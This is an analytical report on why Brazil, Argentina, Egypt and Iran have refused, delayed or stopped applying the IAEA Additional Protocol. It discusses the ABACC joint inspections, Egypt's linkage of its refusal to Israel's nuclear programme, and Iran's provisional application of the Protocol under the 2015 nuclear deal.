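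Naval secrets are harder to protect because the model Protocol's grounds for managed access include commercial secrets but not military ones. Brazil could present much of its reactor design as commercially sensitive, and the procedure that inspectors tested at Iperó suggests that the two sides can find practical solutions. But Brazil cannot obtain the national security exemption that the United States has. An admiral who already considers the treaty unequal is likely to care about this difference as much as about any particular inspection.

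No inspection procedure can resolve Brazil's complaint about disarmament, because the nuclear powers would have as many warheads as before even if the IAEA let Brazil cover every centrifuge. Brazil's condition for signing is only that they make progress on disarmament, so a new American-Russian treaty might give a willing Brazilian government enough reason to sign. New START has expired and no successor has been agreed, so such a treaty looks distant.

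Bargaining over the submarine could also make it harder for Brazil to sign. Brazil has told the other NPT parties that the Protocol is voluntary and cannot be a condition of treaty rights. If it signed to get the Board to approve its naval fuel arrangement, it would be accepting the condition it has opposed for years. The IAEA and the Board would probably do better to settle the special procedures for the fuel on their merits and let Brazil sign later, for reasons it could present as its own.

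## Can joint inspections by Argentina and Brazil replace the Protocol?

Brazil also tells governments that want it to sign the Protocol that its neighbour already inspects it. Since 1992, Argentina and Brazil have checked each other's nuclear plants through ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, and the IAEA inspects both countries as well. Brazil told the 2026 Review Conference that efforts to strengthen safeguards should take account of arrangements that "already provide credible assurances". That is a fair description of ABACC's work on the material the two countries declare, but ABACC has few of the powers that the Protocol gives the IAEA to detect undeclared work.

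### From rivalry to inspection

Argentina and Brazil built up their nuclear industries as rivals. In the late 1970s both had military governments, neither had joined the NPT, and both were working on sensitive technology outside international inspection. In November 1983, Argentina announced that it had learned to enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant in Patagonia it had kept secret. Brazil announced the same achievement in September 1987. Foreign writers often describe an arms race, but the Brazilians Kassenova interviewed emphasized a broad competition between the two countries more.

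Argentina and Brazil began their nuclear cooperation under military rule, signing an agreement in 1980 after they settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river. The civilian presidents who followed, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, showed each other their most sensitive plants. Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu in Argentina in July 1987, and Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Iperó in April 1988. The visits verified nothing, since a presidential tour cannot measure uranium, but they made it harder for either country's military to claim that the other side must never see inside.

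Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, the next presidents of Argentina and Brazil, agreed on a joint accounting system in November 1990. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives the dates of the agreements that followed. On 18 July 1991 the two countries signed the Bilateral Agreement, which created ABACC and commits them to using nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. It entered into force that December, when the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA also signed the Quadripartite Agreement. That agreement took effect in March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT only in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so both had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material before the NPT required it.

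### How the two agencies divide the work

The Quadripartite Agreement is a comprehensive safeguards agreement that includes ABACC as a party, much as the European Union members' agreement with the IAEA includes Euratom. Each government reports its nuclear material to ABACC, which passes the accounts to the IAEA. The two agencies inspect together where they can and share cameras, seals and measuring equipment, but each reaches its own conclusions. The IAEA can do less where ABACC's work is good, but it cannot simply adopt ABACC's findings.

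ABACC is small. A commission of four, two from each country, supervises a secretariat of twelve officers, six from each country, and eleven support staff. The two most senior officers swap roles every year. The inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries and join ABACC part-time for particular missions. Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and vice versa. In 2024, the agency had 100 inspectors on its list and called on 55 of them.

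| ABACC's work in 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 50 | 25 |
| of which for enrichment | 2 | 3 |
| Yearly checks of a plant's whole inventory | 30 | 18 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days in the field | 156 | 387 |

Excluding the design visits, that makes 112 inspections. ABACC carried out slightly more in 2025, 119, with 98 inspectors and the same 75 facilities.

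Brazil had half as many facilities as Argentina in 2024 but took up more than twice as many inspector-days, largely because the operator of the Angra 2 power reactor moved spent fuel from the plant to dry storage from April to September. Spent fuel contains plutonium and is hard to measure again once it is in storage, so inspectors must follow every transfer. ABACC kept inspectors at the site almost continuously and also used some unattended monitoring equipment.

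ABACC also does its own technical work. Inspectors at an enrichment plant need samples of uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive compound that is awkward to transport. ABACC developed a way to absorb the gas in alumina pellets, and its inspectors first used the method in a routine inspection in 2024. ABACC was still working towards IAEA approval for routine use.

### ABACC and the Protocol, power by power

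The Bilateral Agreement covers all nuclear material in all nuclear activities in both countries, so a secret stock of uranium would violate it. But as with ordinary IAEA safeguards, the agreement also applies to material in places that inspectors have no right to access.

| Power | Does ABACC have it? | What the Protocol would add |
|---|---|---|
| Checking declared nuclear material | Yes, and uses it at 75 facilities | Little, apart from more information to compare with the accounts |
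| Learning about research without nuclear material | No | Yearly declarations, and visits to resolve questions about them |
| Going to undeclared sites | No routine right, and no visits reported | Access throughout nuclear sites, and sampling at other places the IAEA names |
| Environmental sampling | Yes, with 56 samples in 2024 | Sampling at many more places |
| Arriving at short notice | Yes, with 17 unannounced inspections in 2024, as well as random ones at short notice | Short-notice visits to places that hold no nuclear material |

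ABACC is strongest in the last two rows of the table. Unannounced inspections give an operator less time to hide something than the 24 hours' notice the IAEA normally gives under the Protocol. ABACC and the IAEA also make random short-notice inspections at the plants that convert uranium and make fuel. But all these inspections take place at declared facilities. If a Brazilian firm made rotor tubes for centrifuges in a workshop with no uranium, Argentine inspectors would have no right to see its production records, and Brazil would not have to tell them the workshop existed.

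The Quadripartite Agreement lets the IAEA request a special inspection in either country, but such a request would be as confrontational there as elsewhere. Argentina could also complain to Brazil directly. If one country seriously violated the Bilateral Agreement, the other could suspend or end it and notify the United Nations. That would be a heavy penalty, but it would not give inspectors any new access.

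### Is it equivalent in practice?

Supporters of ABACC can argue that this comparison gives too much weight to formal rights, because neighbours know things that an inspector from Vienna does not. The two countries' nuclear specialists speak similar languages and have worked together since the 1980s, so an Argentine engineer visiting a Brazilian plant may well notice an odd purchase or hear where a former colleague now works. Argentina also has good reason to look carefully, since it would suffer more than most countries from a Brazilian bomb. ABACC says that inspectors who come from the industry are more effective. Having inspectors nearby has practical advantages too. For example, ABACC carried out its whole inspection plan despite the COVID-19 pandemic.

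Another argument is that in more than thirty years, neither ABACC nor the IAEA has reported that either country diverted nuclear material. Brazil made this argument to the Review Conference, saying that the "dual system delivers concrete results" and citing the IAEA's findings on declared material.

Critics reply that two countries could agree to ignore each other's violations. This is less of a concern for declared material, because the two governments would also have to deceive the IAEA, which takes part in inspections and draws its own conclusions. Some evidence comes from shared equipment. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries in 2024, but ABACC and the IAEA certify such equipment jointly.

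The worry is more serious for undeclared work, where the IAEA has little access. Outsiders would depend on what one government chose to tell them about the other, and could not check whether Argentina, for example, had looked hard for such work in Brazil. ABACC's structure does little to reassure them. Its governing commission has two members from each country, so a majority against either state would need the vote of someone that state had nominated. The inspectors' regular employers are also part of the industries under inspection, and they may want contracts or joint projects with the other country.

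Even without collusion, Argentina and Brazil have less reason to look for violations by each other as they grow closer. ABACC grew out of their rivalry and has helped to end it. In 1991, Argentina had recently emerged from military rule and had reason to worry about what Brazil's armed forces were doing, but this is no longer one of its main concerns. The two governments also share an interest in keeping their enrichment technology private and resisting outside demands for more access.

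The clean record doesn't show that joint inspections can replace the Protocol either, because it covers only declared material. There is little reason to suspect Argentina or Brazil of hiding anything today, since both are democracies and neither is known to want a bomb. Inspectors using the Protocol would therefore probably find nothing alarming, but ABACC still can't look for undeclared material the way they could.

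The closest comparison is Euratom, which has inspected nuclear plants in Europe since around 1960 with its own full-time inspectors. It is considerably larger than ABACC and more independent of national industries, but EU governments still decided that they needed the Protocol, and made Euratom a party to it. Argentina and Brazil could adopt a Protocol that included ABACC, which would keep the agency's role and let its inspectors help with the new visits.

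The two governments could also give ABACC more power without involving the IAEA. For example, they could declare centrifuge workshops and fuel-cycle research to each other and allow visits. That would reassure each government about the other, and would be a real improvement if relations worsened. But Brazil's navy might dislike showing its workshops to Argentines even more than to the IAEA, and other countries would still have to rely on what the two governments told them.

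### What the inspectors themselves conclude

The IAEA cannot reach the broader conclusion for Argentina or Brazil without the Protocol, however well ABACC works. It finds only that their declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, as it does for other holdouts.

ABACC words its own conclusion differently. Its secretariat reported finding no evidence in 2024 that either country had failed to keep its commitments under the Bilateral Agreement. In the report's foreword, the agency's secretary, Marco Marzo, says it concluded that both had "complied with all the terms". Marzo's statement is stronger than the secretariat's finding, because a secret enrichment plant would violate those terms, and ABACC's reported work of inspections, measurements and audits at known facilities could not rule one out.

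ABACC's *Impact of the application of integrated safeguards in the pressurized water reactors* (2026), an abstract on the agency's website, explains that the IAEA proposed the Protocol as part of a stronger system under which it could conclude there were no undeclared materials or activities. The abstract does not present ABACC's inspections as a substitute for the Protocol. The claim that ABACC's work makes the Protocol unnecessary comes mainly from governments.

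Some other governments have accepted part of that claim. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, temporarily accepts a regional arrangement in place of the Protocol when a country wants to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology. This is a political compromise about trade and does not change what the IAEA can conclude.

### Argentina's own position

Argentina has generally seemed more willing than Brazil to accept the Protocol. It has no nuclear submarine programme to protect, and it has long exported research reactors, including to Australia, Egypt and Algeria, so it benefits from a reputation for openness. Diplomats and researchers have usually understood that it would sign together with Brazil but not before it.

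Argentina has good reasons to wait for Brazil before signing the Protocol. The two countries share one safeguards agreement, and ABACC depends on treating them equally. If Argentina signed alone, it would have to tell the IAEA about its research and manufacturing, including some work it might do with Brazil, while Brazil would not. Brazil would also become the only South American state with nuclear power outside the Protocol, and it would be unlikely to welcome its closest nuclear partner putting it in that position. Offending Brazil may harm Argentina more than any demand inspectors could make.

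President Javier Milei's government has moved much closer to the United States but has not publicly moved towards the Protocol. On 12 May 2026, Argentina (2026) asked the Review Conference to add the word "voluntary" to the draft's paragraph on the Protocol, and proposed a separate paragraph recognising bilateral and regional inspection arrangements such as ABACC. It also wanted to delete "as soon as possible" from the call for states to join, because it thought the phrase looked like a deadline, although it had accepted the same phrase in the 2010 action plan. Argentina could still sign later, but a government preparing to sign soon would have little reason to object to that phrase.

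Argentina has been much more willing to defend the IAEA than to give it new access. R24N's *La Argentina condenó las amenazas de Irán contra Rafael Grossi* (2026) reports that in November the foreign ministry condemned an Iranian official's threats against the agency's Argentine director general and supported the agency's independence.

The United States has a chance to ask Argentina for more than joint inspections. Its 123 agreement with Argentina, which American law requires for major nuclear exports, expires on 16 October 2027, and the two governments have been negotiating a replacement. The Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement following the 19th Meeting of the U.S.-Argentina Joint Standing Committee* (2026) records that delegations met in Washington in February and promised to finish the text quickly. They also promised to keep working together on safeguards and export controls,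 but the statement does not mention the Additional Protocol.

By August, Argentine officials were saying that the text was complete and that they hoped to sign it before the end of the year, according to El Litoral's *El Gobierno prepara la firma sobre un acuerdo de cooperación nuclear*. They said negotiators had finished it at the February meeting, which is hard to reconcile with the promise in the joint statement to complete negotiations. The article does not mention the Protocol either, and neither does Río Negro's *Argentina y Estados Unidos avanzan en una agenda común de desarrollo*, which reports on further talks in South Korea in late October about investment, uranium mining and small reactors.

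There is therefore no public sign that Washington is demanding the Protocol. This is fairly weak evidence, because governments rarely publish their demands during a negotiation, and the wording of the new agreement will matter more than any press statement. But a late demand is also unlikely because time is short. The current agreement was signed in February 1996 and took more than nineteen months to enter into force, partly because Argentina's Congress did not approve it until August 1997. If the two governments sign the new one in December 2026, they will have about ten months to bring it into force, and the United States Congress must have 90 days of continuous session to review it. Reopening the text to add a condition that Brazil opposes would risk a gap in cooperation.

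The United States seems to have priorities in Argentina other than inspectors' access. Infobae reports that in September 2025 Argentina became the first Latin American country to join an American programme for small reactors as a contributing partner. El Destape's *Milei busca aprobar en extraordinarias el acuerdo ARTI con Estados Unidos* says that a separate trade agreement with the United States, signed in February 2026 and still unratified in early December, would forbid Argentina to buy reactors, fuel rods or enriched uranium from certain countries. El Destape is strongly hostile to Milei, so its account needs some caution. If that account is right, the United States used the trade deal to restrict who supplies Argentina and gave inspectors' access a lower priority.

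But Milei's plans would make the Protocol more useful. His government wants private companies to take over more of the commercial side of the nuclear industry while the state keeps control of regulation and safeguards, according to iProfesional's *La Argentina y Estados Unidos impulsan la cooperación nuclear para atraer inversiones*. Under the Protocol, Argentina would have to report any new private firm that made centrifuge parts or other listed equipment.

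### Could other regions copy ABACC?

ABACC promotes its approach abroad. In April 2024, its secretary presented the approach at an American workshop on reducing nuclear risks, in a session about nuclear-weapon-free zones. The agency also regularly receives young diplomats from a United Nations disarmament programme. People have suggested similar inspections for other pairs of rivals, but only North and South Korea got as far as agreeing on them.

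In January 1992, as ABACC was starting work, North and South Korea signed a declaration promising not to make nuclear weapons, enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Each could propose sites to inspect in the other country, but the other had to agree to them, and a joint commission was to settle the procedures. The South wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites at short notice, including military ones. The North wanted access to American bases in the South. The talks collapsed within about a year, and neither side ever inspected the other. The agreement allowed for more than ABACC did, since inspectors might have visited undeclared sites. But the Koreas lacked the years of presidential visits and technical cooperation that preceded ABACC, and North Korea was hiding plutonium work that honest inspections would have threatened to expose.

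India and Pakistan are an even worse fit. They already exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every January, under an agreement not to attack them, and some researchers think this could lead to visits. Visits could reduce mistrust about civilian plants. But ABACC exists to confirm that Argentina and Brazil are not making nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan openly have them. A South Asian version would need a different purpose, such as checking a limit on the production of weapons material.

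For the Middle East, researchers at Princeton University, including the physicist Frank von Hippel and the former Iranian nuclear negotiator Seyed Hossein Mousavian, have proposed regional verification alongside the IAEA's as part of a zone free of nuclear weapons. Inspectors from neighbouring states would have a strong motive to find violations, and a government might accept them more easily if its own inspectors could visit their countries in return. The plan also avoids ABACC's main weakness, because neighbours' inspections would add to the IAEA's wider powers rather than serve as a reason to refuse them. Membership would be harder to settle than it was for Argentina and Brazil, which could inspect each other as equals because neither had a bomb. Israel has never joined the NPT and does not let the IAEA inspect its reactor near Dimona. Without Israel, a regional inspectorate would miss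 the site that Arab governments most want inspected.

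## Why does Egypt tie its refusal to Israel?

Egypt has campaigned for half a century to bring Israel's nuclear programme, including the reactor near Dimona, under inspection, and its refusal of the Additional Protocol has become part of that campaign. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981 although Israel stayed outside it. In 1995 Egypt let the treaty become permanent in return for a resolution on ridding the Middle East of nuclear weapons. Israel has still not joined the treaty, so Egypt says it has already done its share and will accept no further inspection duties.

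### The promise of 1995

Israel announced in December 1960 that it was building the Dimona reactor. The next year, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, warned that if Israel acquired nuclear weapons, Egypt would get them too. *Egypt Nuclear Overview*, a history by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, finds no clear decision to build a weapon, though many scholars think Nasser tried to get one. The 1967 war left Egypt without money for its nuclear programme. Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it until February 1981.

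By the time Egypt joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it had made peace with Israel and found that a country outside the treaty could hardly buy a power reactor. It therefore joined partly for its own benefit, although its recent statements focus on Israel's absence from the treaty. Egypt's comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force on 30 June 1982, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Egypt and the Agency*.

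The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its parties had to decide whether to extend it. Egypt threatened to block consensus on making it permanent, since Egypt would then have given up nuclear weapons for good while Israel had made no such commitment. It relented when the conference adopted a Resolution on the Middle East, sponsored by Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The resolution calls on every state in the region to join the treaty and put its nuclear facilities under full IAEA safeguards. It also asks them to take practical steps towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The 2000 Review Conference singled out Israel, by then the only state in the region outside the treaty.

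Egypt says the extension was agreed partly in return for the resolution, and the parties accepted this in 2010, when they called the resolution an integral part of the 1995 package. This gives Egypt a strong political claim on the three sponsors. Its legal claim is weaker, because the NPT remains in force even if the resolution is not carried out. The resolution also could not have covered the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's Board approved two years later.

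### What Egyptian officials have said

Egypt's clearest refusal came in late 2007, shortly after it announced plans for several nuclear power stations. According to AP's *Egypt refuses to sign additional UN nuclear protocols for stricter inspections*, Foreign Minister Ahmed Aboul Gheit contrasted Egypt with Israel, "which chooses to stay outside international legitimacy", in a speech he wrote and his deputy delivered in Cairo. He said Egypt would not accept any additional commitment.

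In the speech, Aboul Gheit also raised objections unrelated to Israel, which would remain even if Israel joined the NPT. Reuters reported that he objected to "attempts by some" to make the Protocol a condition for supplying nuclear technology, and said such demands could leave developing countries permanently dependent on developed ones. He also insisted that the Protocol was voluntary and that the NPT allowed peaceful enrichment.

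More recent statements make the link to Israel less directly. *Egypt renews call for ME free of nuclear weapons* (Ahram Online, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the foreign ministry called for all nuclear facilities in the region to come under IAEA safeguards. It says Egypt sees Israel's refusal as the main obstacle. At the Review Conference on 28 April 2026, Egypt's ambassador called the 1995 resolution a measure of whether the parties' commitments were credible. He also complained that states outside the treaty did not face the restrictions its members did.

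In a statement to the committee on non-proliferation on 4 May 2026, Egypt said that trying to make the Protocol compulsory would violate the treaty and place new burdens on states that keep their commitments, while states outside the treaty bear no similar obligations. Elsewhere in the statement, Egypt demanded that Israel join the treaty immediately and unconditionally. But the passage on the Protocol does not name Israel, and Egypt did not offer to sign the Protocol if Israel joined the treaty. When the conference ended without agreement, Egypt's foreign ministry said the 1995 resolution was still valid, Sada El-Balad reported.

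### What the refusal is meant to achieve

Egyptian officials present the refusal as a matter of principle, but it is also a bargaining position. Western governments want every state to adopt the Protocol, and Egypt is one of the most influential states that have not. If Egypt signed now, those governments would have one less reason to press Israel, and Egypt would have less to offer in a regional deal. By refusing, Egypt also reminds the sponsors of the 1995 resolution at every meeting that they have not carried it out.

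Egypt takes the same approach to other weapons. NTI's *Egypt* notes that the country has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, in protest at Israel's nuclear weapons, and has signed but not ratified the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1996 it signed the treaties banning nuclear tests and creating an African nuclear-weapon-free zone, but it has ratified neither, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Egypt*. This consistency suggests that the policy has aims beyond avoiding IAEA inspectors, though a government that wanted to keep its military options open would behave much the same way.

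Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and its governments have long said that a lasting regional peace must come before any regional zone free of such weapons. An Egyptian Protocol might reassure Israel a little, but Israel is very unlikely to give up its nuclear deterrent in return. Egypt's strategy therefore depends on other governments, above all the United States, putting pressure on Israel.

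Egypt's biggest success after 1995 came at the 2010 Review Conference, where the parties agreed that the UN secretary-general and the three sponsors would convene a conference on the zone in 2012, with every state in the Middle East attending. The organisers took until October 2011 to appoint a facilitator and then postponed the conference indefinitely. In a 2025 account to the UN, Egypt called the postponement a breach of the organisers' obligations and said that all but one country in the region had agreed to attend.

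In April 2013 the Egyptian delegation walked out of a preparatory meeting for the next Review Conference in protest. Informal talks on an agenda, which Israeli officials also attended, ran from that October until June 2014 but did not produce a date. The 2015 Review Conference then failed over plans for a new regional conference. According to L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation*, the United States was prominent among the governments that blocked the text.

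The Arab states then turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In 2018 it told the secretary-general to convene a conference on the zone, which has met almost every year since 2019. Participants have adopted rules of procedure, set up a working committee and discussed the main obligations of a future treaty. *Oman pushes for Middle East free of nuclear weapons* (Tridwip, 2026) reports that by September 2026 they were examining how to structure and enforce such a treaty. The rules require consensus on every decision, so Israel could attend and still block any decision it opposed.

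Israel has not attended any session, and the United States has refused to attend as an observer. At the seventh session in November 2026, Russia's envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, called Israel's absence the main obstacle, according to the Iranian news site Javan Online. He said the American absence was regrettable but had no practical importance for the talks. It does not affect day-to-day drafting, but the United States is the government most able to persuade Israel to attend.

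Egypt also wins votes at the IAEA. In September 2026 the agency's General Conference adopted its annual resolution calling for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026). Sada El-Balad reported a vote of 112 in favour and none against, but the resolution does not bind Israel.

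These gains are hard to attribute to Egypt's refusal of the Protocol. The 1995 resolution is older than the Protocol. In 2010 Egypt could press its case because Review Conferences decide by consensus, and in 2018 the Arab states had enough votes to win. The best evidence that refusing the Protocol helped is that the 2010 action plan both encouraged states to adopt it and gave Egypt its conference mandate, so the two may have been part of one trade. Even if they were, what Egypt offered was its agreement to the text, which it could have given with a Protocol already in force.

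### The Arab states that joined anyway

Seven Arab states brought a Protocol into force while Israel's position stayed the same: Jordan in 1998, Kuwait in 2003, Libya in 2006, the United Arab Emirates in 2010, Morocco and Bahrain in 2011, and Iraq in 2012. Better relations with Israel do not explain their decisions either, since only Jordan had made peace with Israel before it joined. The Emirates, Bahrain and Morocco did not establish full relations until 2020, and Iraq, Kuwait and Libya have none.

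These states also continued to complain about Israel. In May 2026 Kuwait called Israel's uninspected nuclear programme an "unacceptable exceptional situation", according to UN Transcripts' *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026). At the same meeting Libya read out the Arab Group's statement that the Protocol is voluntary, twenty years after bringing its own into force. The UAE Mission to the UN (2025) called the Protocol "indispensable" for credible assurances about undeclared work, yet the Emirates renewed their commitment to the regional zone in November 2026, the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad reported.

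A government can therefore campaign against Israel's exemption and still accept the Protocol. Egypt does not seem to have directly addressed the comparison with Kuwait, but it told the 2026 conference that each state makes a sovereign decision about the Protocol. By that reasoning, Kuwait's choice creates no duty for Egypt. This is legally correct, but it doesn't explain why Israel's absence should lead Egypt to refuse the Protocol when Kuwait, which has the same grievance, accepted it.

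A better defence of Egypt's refusal is that the Arab states that joined were in different positions. Libya was giving up a weapons programme, Iraq was recovering from sanctions and invasion, and the Emirates wanted reactors. Egypt has led the campaign for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East since 1974 and has fought four major wars with Israel, so its signature would matter more than Bahrain's and it has more reason to hold out for something in return. But each Arab state that joins makes Egypt's refusal less effective, because it is harder to argue that Israel's status makes the Protocol unacceptable.

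### Unreported experiments at Inshas

Egypt's own record gives inspectors a reason to want more access. In 2004 the IAEA followed up published information about nuclear work that Egypt had not declared. It reported its findings to the Board in February 2005, and Goldschmidt (2009), in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt*, lists them. Egypt had failed to declare:

- 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used on the way to uranium metal or enrichment;
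- 3 kilograms of uranium metal and 9.5 kilograms of imported thorium compounds;
- unused fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 percent, some of which scientists had dissolved in experiments;
- the irradiation of uranium and thorium samples, which scientists then dissolved in three laboratories.

Irradiating uranium and dissolving it are early steps towards separating plutonium, so the IAEA took the work seriously. But the amounts were small compared with the roughly ten tonnes of natural uranium from which, by the agency's measure, a state might make a first bomb.

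Egypt could legally have done all this if it had reported it. The government blamed differing interpretations of its safeguards agreement, particularly after changes to the system in the mid-1990s. This is a weak excuse for failing to list imported uranium, since states have had to report their nuclear material from the start. The IAEA called the repeated failures "a matter of concern" but found no policy of concealment. It welcomed Egypt's cooperation, which the United States also praised. The Board never declared Egypt in non-compliance.

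After October 2006, Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority searched the country for nuclear material and found more unreported material, including several items of depleted uranium. In 2007 and 2008, environmental samples from Inshas, the nuclear research centre near Cairo, contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Egypt thought the particles might have come from contaminated containers used to transport radioisotopes. That is plausible, because the main producers of medical isotopes used highly enriched uranium at the time, but the IAEA had not identified the source.

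In its safeguards report for 2008, which leaked, the agency nevertheless declared the issues from 2005 "no longer outstanding". It said it would investigate the particles as part of its normal work and concluded, as usual, that Egypt's declared material remained in peaceful use. Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, thought this too reassuring. He objected that the agency had not told the Board promptly about the particles or the additional material, and had not explained how it had resolved the earlier questions. But he said there were no grounds to conclude that Egypt had deliberately evaded safeguards.

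Poor administration explains much of Egypt's safeguards record. The Atomic Energy Authority told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the legal power to control all nuclear material in the country. Egypt's *National Progress Report* describes the remedy, a 2010 law that covers safeguards and created an independent nuclear regulator reporting to the prime minister.

The Protocol would have made both problems easier to investigate. Egypt would have had to describe every building at Inshas, and inspectors could have taken samples in any of them. Preparing to join can also make a government check its records. South Korea, for example, admitted to undeclared nuclear work in 2004 as it prepared to apply the Protocol. Goldschmidt suggested that Egypt could reassure other countries by applying the Protocol's measures, even if it would not sign.

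### The reactors at El Dabaa

Foreign suppliers once had considerable influence over Egypt's nuclear policy. In 1974 President Richard Nixon agreed to provide eight reactors, but the deal collapsed after the United States added conditions Egypt would not accept. The difficulty of buying reactors then helped persuade Egypt to ratify the NPT. When Egypt revived its plans in 2006, some experts thought the United States might help if Egypt signed the Protocol and gave up enrichment and reprocessing. But by late 2007, Russia, China and Kazakhstan had already offered to cooperate with Egypt.

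Egypt chose to buy power reactors from Russia, which did not require it to adopt the Protocol. The two governments signed an agreement in November 2015 for four reactors of 1,200 megawatts each at El Dabaa, on the Mediterranean coast. Russia is lending Egypt up to 25 billion dollars, about 85 percent of the expected cost, and will supply the fuel throughout the plant's life. Work on the first reactor began in 2022 and on the fourth in 2024.

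The plant will be fairly easy to inspect because it will run on imported low-enriched fuel, which the IAEA can track under Egypt's existing agreement. But without the Protocol, inspectors will have much less access to research and manufacturing elsewhere in the country, while Egypt trains many more nuclear engineers. Egypt has no enrichment plant, and the Russian fuel contract removes the main commercial reason to build one, though Egypt still claims the right to do so.

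El Dabaa took away the best inducement that the United States and other Western suppliers had. Before 2015 they could have offered Egypt a large nuclear power station in return for the Protocol, but Egypt no longer needs one from them. Russia now has more influence, because Egypt will depend on it for fuel, parts and credit for decades. But Russia insists that the Protocol is voluntary and has shown no interest in using that influence. Other governments could still offer more reactors or technology, but these would be worth less to Egypt than its first nuclear power station, and the offer would confirm Aboul Gheit's complaint about suppliers' conditions.

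### What might change Egypt's position

Egyptian officials most often ask that Israel join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons and put all its facilities under safeguards. According to NTI, Egypt refuses any new non-proliferation agreement until that happens. But Egypt has avoided promising to sign the Protocol once Israel joins the NPT, and its objections to compulsory duties and supply conditions would still give it reasons to hold back.

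A simultaneous exchange might be easier than asking Israel to move first. In November 2013 Mohamed Shaker, a retired ambassador who chaired the Egyptian Council for Foreign Affairs, circulated a draft framework under which every state in the region would commit to all the main treaties on weapons of mass destruction. The plan would have required Egypt to join the chemical and biological weapons conventions and Israel to join the NPT. It did not lead to negotiations, but it showed that Egypt was prepared to drop some of its refusals as part of a regional deal.

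In *The Middle East and the NPT*, an interview with Nosenko (2026), the former foreign minister Nabil Fahmy also stressed the need for "serious arms control talks" within the region and said that the Review Conference would not resolve the Middle East's tensions. At the sixth session of the UN zone conference, Egypt urged Israel to attend and proposed exploring ways to bring in the absent parties, according to a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute (*Statement by Egypt at the Sixth Session of the Conference*). Israel's attendance alone would probably not persuade Egypt to sign, but it would allow the two countries to negotiate.

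A regional treaty could also require the Protocol. The treaty establishing the Central Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone, in force since 2009, requires its five members to adopt it. A Middle Eastern zone would need at least as much inspection. If Israel gave up its weapons, its neighbours would want to know that it had kept no hidden plutonium, and they could not learn this from ordinary safeguards on declared material. Egypt would then have a strong interest in seeing the Protocol applied to Israel, and could hardly demand that without accepting it too.

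## What happened when Iran applied the Protocol and then stopped?

Brazil and Egypt have never applied the Protocol, but Iran has done so twice. It signed in December 2003 but has never ratified, and inspectors have had the wider access the Protocol gives them for just over seven of the 23 years since.

| Period | Status of the Protocol in Iran | What brought the change |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2003 to February 2006 | Signed and applied voluntarily | An agreement with Britain, France and Germany |
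| February 2006 to January 2016 | Not applied | The Board reported Iran to the Security Council |
| 16 January 2016 to 23 February 2021 | Applied provisionally under Article 17 | The 2015 nuclear deal |
| Since 23 February 2021 | Not applied | A law of Iran's parliament, after American sanctions returned |

Some press reports put the last change in 2023, but the IAEA's status list gives February 2021.

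### The first attempt, 2003–2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Over the next year the IAEA established that Iran had hidden centrifuge work from it for about 18 years. In October 2003, while the IAEA's Board was considering whether to report this to the Security Council, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, sign the Protocol and apply it before ratification. The Europeans said this should allow the Board to deal with the matter itself.

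Iran sent its first declarations under the Protocol in May 2004. It is hard to tell how much the Protocol contributed in these years, because Iran allowed some of the best-known visits, including those to the Parchin military complex in 2005, voluntarily, not because the Protocol required them. The deal broke down after Iran resumed uranium conversion in August 2005. In February 2006 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol within days.

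By late 2007 the IAEA was warning that it knew less and less about Iran's current programme. Iran was by then building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and did not disclose it until September 2009. Even if Iran had still been applying the Protocol, inspectors might not have found Fordow earlier, because they would have needed a reason to ask about that mountain.

### Why the 2015 deal stopped short of ratification

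The 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran promised to apply the Protocol provisionally from the day the relief began. It notified the IAEA on 7 January 2016 that it would do so under Article 17, and started on 16 January.

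Iran's government could wait up to eight years before asking parliament to ratify the Protocol. It promised to do so in October 2023, or sooner if the IAEA had already reached the broader conclusion for Iran. At the same point, the American administration was to ask Congress to lift permanently the sanctions that the president had until then only waived. Many members of both legislatures opposed the deal, and votes in 2015 might have ended it. Applying the Protocol provisionally let inspectors in at once, and each government could hold back its permanent concession until it had seen how the other behaved. But each could also withdraw its temporary concession.

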